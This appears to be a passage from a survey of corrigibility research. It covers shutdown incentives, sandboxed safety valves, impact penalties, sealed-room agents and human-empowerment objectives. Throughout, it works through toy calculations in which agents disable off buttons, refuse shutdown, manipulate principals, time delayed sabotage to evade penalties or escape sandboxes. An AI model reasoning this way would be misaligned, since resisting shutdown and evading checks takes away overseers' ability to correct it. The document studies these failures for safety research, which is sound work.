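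Discounting weakens the case against a finite bonus for obedience. If the agent with the off button can never earn more than 1 per step, discounting limits the value of its whole future to 10, so a bonus of 11 is enough to outweigh it. That bonus becomes too small if the agent learns to earn 2 per step, so ranking obedience strictly above reward matters most for agents that improve.

Benavoli and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn such a ranking from examples of human preferences. If the examples don't record whether the human asked for shutdown, the agent learns whichever response was more common and applies it everywhere. They suggest building in the shutdown layer and having the agent learn only the task layer, but leave the implementation to future work.

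A strict ranking also has trouble with uncertainty. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to drive out for coffee. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown instruction avoids most of this difficulty because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. But in their model the agent chooses whether to comply, while a real agent can only make compliance more or less likely. If it ranks that probability first, raising it from 0.999 to 0.9991 takes priority over any amount of other work, and the agent may spend all its time checking the shutdown mechanism. Treating small differences as ties would let it work again, but a self-improving agent could then weaken the switch through a series of changes that are each small enough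 to count as a tie.

### Comparing only lives of equal length

Besides his theorem about agents that prefer to stay on, Elliott Thornley proved that an agent with enough preferences between outcomes to be useful will often either prefer the shutdown button pressed or prefer it unpressed. He therefore proposes a different approach, in which the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between being shut down after one step and running for a hundred.

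Having no preference differs from being indifferent. An agent indifferent between a short life and a long one would choose the long one if it came with a small added reward. An agent with incomplete preferences would still have no preference between them, so the reward would not give it a reason to prolong its life.

At a 0.2 risk of being shut down, the agent with the off button would disable it, because disabling it is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 8.2 on average. Under Thornley's proposal, the agent compares long histories only with other long ones. If nobody presses the button, leaving it alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, since disabling it takes an unrewarded step. The short history is worth 1, and disabling the button doesn't improve it. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the button alone and none to disable it.

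Hudson objects that this approach can reduce performance and does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were certain. Suppose a command will take effect with probability 0.999. Tidying up is worth 2 whether or not the agent survives, while starting a new project is worth 10 if it survives and nothing if it does not. The project's expected value is only 0.01. An agent that gave surviving and being shut down equal weight, however unlikely one of them was, would value the project at 5 and start it. The objection is serious if the project is something like hiding a backup copy.

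Some of the lost performance may come from accidents. If a wreck counts as a shorter history, a rover that is neutral about length has no reason to take a slower route around the rocks. Thornley and colleagues have also trained simple agents in grid worlds, using a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length of history. The agents learned to vary the length while still pursuing their goal, whichever length they chose. Training can therefore produce the pattern in small worlds, but these agents had no way to build successors or rewrite themselves.

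### An agent that wants to be off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal. Martin and colleagues had suggested something similar for AIXI with negative rewards. An agent too weak to reach the off button works instead, while one strong enough to be dangerous reaches it and switches itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

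Conitzer puts the agent inside two nested sandboxes, with the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it and reach the button. For example, visiting a particular public website could trigger the shutdown, so an agent that gained unrestricted internet access could switch itself off at once. To catch an agent that can manipulate people, the designers could add puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than actual manipulation.

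His informal proof that nobody will then create a dangerous system rests on four assumptions about each dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between the two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

Self-improvement threatens the second assumption because an agent might skip the intermediate levels between tests. *The Law of Stop* argues that the fourth assumption in particular is something no engineer can supply. Conitzer has the same worry, because developers may respond to every shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox.

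The amount of work such an agent does depends on how strictly it ranks its goals. Suppose being off is worth 100 to it and a future of uninterrupted work is worth 10. Spending one unrewarded step on an escape attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 1.1 per cent. If the agent strictly ranks being off above work, it puts escape first whenever there is any chance of success. Conitzer expects that designers can get the agent to give up soon and work, and recommends puzzles that an agent solves either at once or never. Such puzzles would also help prevent people from coming to depend on a system that escapes after years of service.

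The proposal abandons the 2015 requirement that an agent have no incentive to cause its own shutdown, and it does not remove the incentive to gain power. Conitzer notes that an agent unable to switch itself off may gather power to do so, and might build other AI systems to make sure it stays off. The agent would then have literally fulfilled its primary goal, but the systems it built would still be running.

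### Attainable utility preservation

All these proposals depend on somebody saying what counts as obedience. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli instead limit side effects in general with attainable utility preservation. The designers pick a set of auxiliary goals that the agent does not actually pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them. In a simple form, the agent's reward becomes

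$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is the best value the agent could attain for auxiliary goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the agent with the off button could earn 1 per step on any auxiliary goal by pursuing it instead of its task. The risk of a press is again 0.2. After a step of doing nothing, each auxiliary goal is worth $0.8\times9=7.2$, and after disabling the button it is worth 9. With $\lambda=1$, disabling the button therefore incurs a penalty of 1.8. This exceeds the 0.8 the agent would gain on its task, so it leaves the button alone. An ordinary step of work leaves the auxiliary values at 7.2 and incurs no penalty.

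The same penalty works at any risk $p$ of a press, because the gain from disabling the button is $9p-1$ and the penalty is $9p$. The designers do not have to mention the button or estimate the risk. However, the result depends on the auxiliary goals giving as much reward as the task. If the agent improves until the task gives a reward of 2 per step while the auxiliary goals still give 1, the gain becomes $18p-2$ and the penalty stays at $9p$, so the agent disables the button at any risk above about 22 per cent.

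The same penalty also discourages useful improvements. Suppose nobody is about to press the button, and one unrewarded step would raise the agent's output on every goal from 1 to 1.2. The upgrade would add 0.8 to the value of the task, but it would raise each auxiliary value from 9 to 10.8 and so incur a penalty of 1.8, which leads the agent to turn it down. A cautious principal may want this, but the agent would also turn down better tools and training, because the penalty does not distinguish between competence and dangerous influence.

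The penalty can even conflict with obedience. If the agent has to switch itself off when asked, its attainable value for each auxiliary goal drops from 9 to 0, which costs 9. Nayebi avoids this by placing low impact below deference. His version also allows for an agent that doesn't know the exact state of the world, by comparing what it expects with and without its move:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\big|.$$

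Each $u_i$ scores the state on one auxiliary measure, such as whether the switch works. The agent's belief about the next state is $b'$ after its move and $b_\varnothing$ after doing nothing. In the 2025 version, doing nothing meant the whole world stood still, so the agent could incur a penalty for changes that other people made. In the 2026 version, the rest of the world keeps changing for one step while the agent does nothing.

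That repair can leave delayed effects unpenalized. Suppose the agent sets a timer that will cut the wire to its off switch in ten steps. One step later, the switch works as it would have if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for the switch. When the timer goes off, the wire breaks whether or not the agent does anything at that moment, so the agent again gets no penalty. The human would still have to approve the timer, but might not understand what it was for.

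If the smallest possible impact penalty is tiny, it may not outweigh the task reward. One of the 2026 version's suggestions for such cases is to ignore impacts below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, twenty changes of 0.04 could add up to 0.8 without any penalty. A self-improving agent might also build a program that works on the agent's task but takes no orders from the agent. The agent's own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals would stay about the same, while the program would have all the influence that the penalty was supposed to limit.

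### Charging an agent for its empowerment

A more direct way to counter a drive for control is to reverse it by penalizing the agent for each bit of its own empowerment. In an open cell of the grid, the agent has 2.32 bits. With a penalty of 0.1 per bit, a job that gives a reward of 1 per step yields only about 0.77 after the penalty. The value of the agent's future then falls from 10 to 7.7, so it has less to lose from shutdown. If the penalty rises above about 0.43 per bit, the agent prefers to be off.

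The more control a job requires, the more the penalty interferes with useful work. An agent that can do its job equally well from a corner moves there and has 1.58 bits of empowerment, which may be harmless. But a surgical robot needs precise control over what it observes, and the penalty gives it a reason to be less precise.

The agent can also lower its empowerment without giving up any influence over the world. In the room with three switches and three lamps, its empowerment is 3 bits as long as it can see the lamps. If it unplugs its camera, its empowerment falls to zero, although the switches still control the lamps. A principal could prevent this by measuring the agent's effects with separate sensors.

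Variational empowerment is an especially poor basis for a penalty because it is a lower bound on the agent's actual empowerment. For the agent under a visible 20 per cent override, the estimate was 1.86 bits with a perfect guesser and 1.06 bits with a poorly trained one. A self-improving agent could therefore reduce the penalty by making its guesser worse. To limit the agent's control, designers would need an upper bound, or at least a guesser that the agent could not alter.

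### The sealed room

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed limiting what the agent has reason to influence. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. It works in episodes of fixed length and tries to maximise only the reward in the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, so anything the agent might achieve in the outside world would come too late to increase that reward.

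Suppose an episode has ten steps without discounting, and honest work gives the agent a reward of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total. If the agent needed outside accomplices to seize the keyboard, somebody would have to open the door, and the agent would gain nothing from the plan. If it could seize the keyboard from inside the room in two unrewarded steps and then give itself 1 per step, it would get 8. The room therefore protects the outside world much better than it protects the operator. The agent also has a reason to keep the operator from leaving early.

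The agent still has to learn that the outside world cannot affect its reward. It might adopt a model in which events after the episode change the reward it has already received. Cohen and his co-authors rule this out in the long run by favouring models that need little memory and assuming, roughly, that accurate models need more memory if they include this effect. Their result is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee good behaviour in the early episodes.

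These limits rule out a considerable amount of useful work. The agent can answer questions and draft plans, but it cannot run a factory or supervise an experiment that lasts longer than an episode. It also has no reason to improve itself for later episodes, although its designers may do that for it. If the operator carries a program out of the room, the program is no longer subject to the room's limits. The agent gains nothing by making that program either dangerous or corrigible.

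An empowerment bonus would undermine the arrangement if it counted control beyond the end of the episode. The agent could then gain something from the outside world, so it would have a reason to get the door opened.

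## Making human empowerment the agent's goal

Limiting an agent's influence also limits its usefulness. Designers could instead let the agent keep its influence but have it maximise a human's empowerment rather than its own. Such an agent would seem to have good reason to keep that human in charge.

### A replacement for robot laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) point out that a machine cannot reliably apply a word like "harm", and they replace each law with a measure of influence. Human empowerment, the influence of the human's actions on what the human later senses, replaces the law against harm. "Transfer empowerment", the influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses, replaces the law of obedience. The robot's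 own empowerment replaces the law of self-protection.

A robot that serves only the first measure picks the action

$$a^R=\arg\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}_H(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where $s'$ is the situation after the robot's action and $\mathfrak{E}_H$ is the usual empowerment formula with the human's actions and sensors in it. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot has a reason to clear the way without knowing where the person wants to go.

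Another simulation includes a safety mechanism that turns the robot off whenever the person comes too close. The robot's own empowerment is zero inside this shutdown zone, so a robot driven by it stays out. Transfer empowerment is higher in a ring at the edge of the zone, because when the robot is there, the person can stop it or leave it running by taking a step. A robot that maximises transfer empowerment therefore has a reason to stay where the person can stop it.

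This is promising for corrigibility, but it is a weak kind of obedience. Suppose a robot responds differently to four spoken directions and to "stop", which gives the person $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits of influence. If it treated "stop" like "north", the person would have only 2 bits. But if it walked north when told "stop" and halted when told "north", the person would still have 2.32 bits. Salge and Polani note that the calculation rewards any consistent response. They expect people to learn what each signal does, but that is little help to someone who has to stop the robot in an emergency.

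### Which doors to open

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors for a person whose destination it does not know. Door A is too small for the person, B leads to one place, and C and D both lead to another. With every door shut, the person can only stay put and has 0 bits of empowerment. Opening B gives them 1 bit, and opening B and C gives them $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Opening A or D as well adds nothing. A robot that tried to guess the destination might open only B for a person who wanted to go through C.

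The same goal can lead an assistant to shut a door. Suppose a person in a hall is about to enter a tunnel, where they would have three options (go forward, go back or stay put), or 1.58 bits. If the assistant shuts the tunnel, they stay in the hall with four options, or 2 bits, so an assistant that looks only one step ahead shuts it. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) describes a test by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant had learned to open doors for another agent. With a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked that agent's path to an area with few options. With a longer horizon, it got out of the way, and the other agent reached a large reward at the end of a tunnel.

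Du and colleagues add human empowerment to the robot's ordinary reward, multiplied by a weight $c$ that the designers choose. They first simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. In 100 trials, an assistant that tried to infer the goal always succeeded when it considered two candidates and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when neither candidate was right, and to 50 per cent when it considered every cell. It typically failed by putting a block on the goal, and the person then waited next to the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the goal was inferred correctly.

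Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override their commands. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's reward included a rough substitute for empowerment, and 17 per cent of the time when it did not. The substitute was the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random trials. Because the player and copilot steer the same craft, giving one more control also gives the other more. The experiment therefore cannot show what a copilot would do if it had to choose between the player's control and its own.

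### Cannell's argument from convergence

Du and colleagues recommend empowerment for cases where a person's goal is hard to infer. Cannell makes a much larger claim. He argues that almost any goal in the distant future first requires the same things, such as knowledge, wealth, health and influence, so that long-term goals converge on empowerment. A safe AI would then not need a detailed model of human values, because empowering people would serve whatever values they have. He holds that at least one of four claims must be true:

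1. Goals do not converge on empowerment in realistic environments.
2. A drive for approximate empowerment is not useful for general AI.
3. General AI will not learn models of itself and of others.
4. An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell thinks the first three are unlikely. If the fourth is true, an altruistic AI may be nearly as easy to build as a selfish one, because its designers would only have to apply the same calculation to people's situations instead of the AI's own. He admits that alignment still would not be automatic.

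The list omits the view that, even if the first three claims are false, an AI will find it much harder to identify people and work out what they can do and perceive than to do the same for itself. Salge and Polani call this a non-trivial problem. If the two designs differ only slightly, a small error in training could also turn an altruistic AI into a selfish one. The error might be hard to notice. Cannell expects both kinds of AI to seek power and doubts that anyone could tell them apart by their words and actions alone.

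Convergence is also less convincing for the goals people have now. Someone who spends their savings on a last journey gives up options on purpose. Cannell replies that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change as people become "posthuman", so permanently locking them into an AI could be disastrous. That may be a reason not to lock them in, but it does not justify an assistant that works against them today.

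### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. It uses "effective" empowerment, which measures the influence of what the human usually does rather than the maximum possible influence. A programmer writing predictable text has little effective empowerment, so the assistant should write that text and stop at the next real decision.

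To train such an assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points. A language model estimates the probability $\hat\pi$ of what came next, and the assistant learns to write the longest continuation that is still predictable enough:

$$i^*=\max\{i:\,-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\}.$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program up to the cut, split into small pieces of text called tokens, and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta=0.32$, the whole continuation must have a probability above 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5, the first three have a combined probability of 0.86 and all four have 0.43, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

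*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* tested its new method in simulations where the language model Gemma 3 27B played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The method raised Gemma's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a conventionally trained baseline. But Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, so the assistants had learned to predict the same programmer they then helped. The abstract of the version that later appeared at the 2026 conference ICML omits the 192 per cent figure and gives only results with real people.

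Each of the 18 participants in that study worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, with $\eta=4$, and the other was a model without that training whose suggestions were at most 20 tokens long. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | Empowerment training | Untrained model |
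|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Participants rejected more than 90% of each assistant's suggestions.

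The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less, but weaker evidence about empowerment. The method uses the unpredictability of the next token, which is only an upper limit on how much that token influences the future. A programmer's choice among ten variable names may be hard to predict, even though the program would do the same thing with any of them. The study also does not test obedience, because participants could reject any suggestion and the assistant had no way to resist. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would produce a power-seeking agent, a risk they do not see in their own method.

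### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a narrower goal in 2024, which he and Ram Potham then set out in a short paper, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025). The AI's only goal would be to empower its principal to understand, guide, correct and control it. An agent that is supposed to cure cancer and also be corrigible has a reason to resist anyone who interrupts the cure. Without a second goal, the agent would preserve itself only so that its principal could keep using it, and a shutdown command would immediately override that.

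Potham and Harms explain the goal with short stories. An agent with this goal draws cats when told to. Cat pictures do not affect anybody's power to correct it, but ignoring even one command would weaken its principal's ability to correct it by speaking. An agent told to throw away the food in a pantry fails if it gives the usable cans to a food bank. An agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust also fails, because it is pursuing something other than its principal's control.

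Harms accepts that such an agent would be amoral. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he called the plan "extremely dangerous" and argued that slowing down AI development would be much wiser. Potham and Harms want principals to be certified, and they want technical limits on harmful actions that apply whatever the principal commands. These limits would have to lie outside the agent's goal for corrigibility to remain its only goal.

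They also suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because an agent trying to empower its principal has a reason to get better at doing so. This might correct small flaws, but not a mistake about who the principal is. Potham and Harms propose experiments on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but report none. Harms told Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed.

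Harms's essays of 2024 include an attempt at a formula, which he labelled "faux" corrigibility. Its central term measures the principal's power roughly as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(d_v)-v(d_{v'})\big].$$

Here $v$ is a set of values the principal might hold, $d_v$ is what happens if they hold those values, and $d_{v'}$ is what happens if they hold different values $v'$. On this account, a principal has power if the world goes better by their values than it would if they had wanted something else.

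Suppose the principal wants either tea or coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. An assistant that always serves the right drink scores 1 when $v$ and $v'$ differ. Now suppose it also destroys the whole supply of the other drink, which is worth −9 to anyone who prefers that drink. It then scores 10, because the measure compares a tea drinker's cup of tea, worth 1, with a world that has no tea left, worth −9. On its own, the term gives the agent a reason to destroy whatever its principal doesn't want. A strong penalty for side effects might prevent this, but then much of the protection would come from the penalty rather than the term.

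### Switching off a useful assistant

Suppose the principal orders the assistant that operates the doors to shut down, and the doors will stay shut once it is off. While the assistant is running, the principal can stay put or reach either of two places, which gives them 1.58 bits of empowerment. A working off button adds a fourth outcome, staying put with the assistant off, and raises their empowerment to 2 bits, so the assistant has a reason to keep the button working. But once the principal presses it, the assistant has a reason to refuse, because obeying would leave them with 0 bits at every later step and refusing would leave them with 1.58.

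Suppose the assistant adds up the person's empowerment over time with a discount factor of 0.9, and the principal presses the button with probability $p$ at each step. If the assistant obeys, its score is

$$\frac{2}{1-0.9(1-p)},$$

while a disabled button gives 15.8. The assistant leaves the button working only if $p$ is below about 2.9 per cent. It prefers a principal who has the option of switching it off and hardly ever uses it. Salge and Polani describe a similar pattern in an agent that likes having the option of jumping off a cliff but does not jump.

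The goal of empowering humans conflicts with corrigibility over shutdown, and a better measure of power does not remove the conflict. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure human power by how well people could pursue a wide variety of goals, aggregated across people and over time. Their agent favours high-scoring actions but does not always take the best one. They conclude that it would ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes, as a corrigible agent should. But it might also manipulate people's beliefs, and would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused.

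Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to count these effects as undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power. This may be a fair view of what benefits people, but an agent that judges for itself whether its shutdown would disempower people is not corrigible. Salge and Polani call the off switch a crude tool, because a robot that stops during vital work can hurt someone.

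Potham and Harms require unconditional deference, but it is not clear that this follows from the goal they give the agent. The principal can no longer guide an agent that is off, so an agent that adds up its principal's power over time might refuse a shutdown order to preserve many later opportunities for correction. An agent that considers only whether the principal's present order takes effect would obey, but it would be myopic.

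### Power that people cannot spend or use

People often exercise power by giving some of it up. Du and colleagues found that if the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented the landing. An assistant that protects a person's options could similarly stop them from giving away their savings.

One possible remedy is to count the goals a person could achieve, including the goal of giving something up. Suppose a person has one of four possible goals, including giving their savings to their daughter. If the assistant blocks the gift, three of the four goals are achievable, which scores 0.75 per step, or 7.5 in total. If it permits the gift, all four are achievable until the person makes it, and only one is afterwards. Before the assistant knows which goal the person has, permitting gifts scores about 8.3, so it plans to permit them. Once it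 learns that the person wants to make the gift now, permitting scores only $1+0.9\times2.5=3.25$, so it does better to block the gift and score 7.5. A corrigible agent would transfer the money when told to. The assistant would do so only if it kept to its original plan, and an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to abandon that plan.

Controls that are too complex to use raise the opposite problem, because the person has power in theory but can't exercise it. A panel with 20 switches gives someone 20 bits of empowerment if every combination of settings has a different effect, even if they understand only three switches. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone with an internet connection billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can work out which. The usual formula still counts this as an option that they all have.

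Effective empowerment does not solve this. It is at most 3 bits if the person uses only the three switches they understand, but 20 bits if they flip all 20 at random. An assistant could therefore raise its score by withholding the manual. Cannell suggests counting only actions that a person could feasibly work out. Heitzig and Potham include a model of how people behave, but they warn that faulty training could give the agent a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world. Such a model might, for example, overestimate what people can do.

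Corrigibility and human empowerment can be compatible in this case if the measure of empowerment counts only what the principal understands. Potham and Harms include understanding in their goal. Without that condition, the off switch could be one of the 17 switches that the principal cannot identify.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves one person may take options away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total effective empowerment over time was lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to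 infer and serve the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant could do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody had trained the assistants to harm anyone. In one layout, an assistant that could not pull boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box, because freeing them would not have helped the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as noise. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. The 27 per cent figure may also be low partly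 because the comparison is with an assistant that acts at random, which presumably sometimes freezes the bystander too.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the assistant disempowers the bystander. Suppose the assistant takes four more actions, counted with discounting, that help the user and harm the bystander than the random assistant does, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment value by at least 0.5. The bystander then loses at least 2, and ends up worse off if the assistant's other choices restore less than that. The result is close to simple arithmetic, but it shows that disempowerment depends on the assistant's choices as well as the layout.

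They then trained assistants to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

If the user is the only principal, corrigibility and the user's empowerment do not conflict here, but neither protects the bystander. A corrigible assistant would stop or resume blocking the bystander whenever the user told it to. An assistant that serves both people protects the bystander better, but may have to disobey the user to do so. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to redistribute power between people, which would bring it into conflict with a principal who stood to lose power.

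### Changed wishes and the assistant's own power

Empowerment does not depend on what a person wants, so an assistant that maximises it loses nothing by changing that person's wishes, and can even gain. Suppose the principal of the door assistant would press the off button with probability 0.1 at each step. Leaving the principal and the button alone is worth 10.5 to the assistant, and disabling the button is worth 15.8. Persuading the principal never to press a working button is worth the most, 20, because the principal keeps the extra option and the assistant keeps running. Corrigibility forbids such manipulation.

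Effective empowerment removes this advantage because it doesn't count options the principal never uses, but it gives the agent a reason to make the principal less predictable. A measure based on the principal's goals would have a different weakness, because the agent could persuade the principal to want whatever is easiest to provide. Potham and Harms rule out manipulation in their description of a corrigible agent, but a designer would still need to turn that description into something the agent can learn.

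The assistant also needs power of its own to give people more options. It has to keep running, and more energy, better tools and more knowledge would help it do more. Its own empowerment is now only a means, but it still gives the assistant a reason to resist shutdown, and that reason grows stronger as the assistant becomes more capable. If the assistant improves until the person has 15 possible outcomes instead of three, the off button adds only 0.09 bits to the person's empowerment, while a shutdown would remove 3.9 bits. The assistant then disables the button if the risk of a press is above about 0.26 per cent per step, compared with 2.9 per cent before.

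An assistant whose goal is its principal's empowerment has a reason not to take control from the principal that a selfish agent lacks. Salge and Polani observe that control over a shared part of the world is a limited resource, so an assistant that takes it from its principal lowers its own score. But the assistant may still gain control over things the principal cannot influence, or defend itself when its survival gives the principal more options than the off switch does.

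Salge and Polani also describe a computer game in which a companion character, driven partly by its own empowerment, avoided standing where the player could shoot it. The programmers reduced this avoidance by having the companion assume that the player would never kill it. The door assistant could similarly assume that nobody will press the button. It would then value a working button at 20 and a disabled one at 15.8, so it would leave the button working. This protects a button that cuts the power directly. But if the assistant has to carry out the shutdown itself, pressing the button contradicts the assumption just when the principal needs the assistant to obey.
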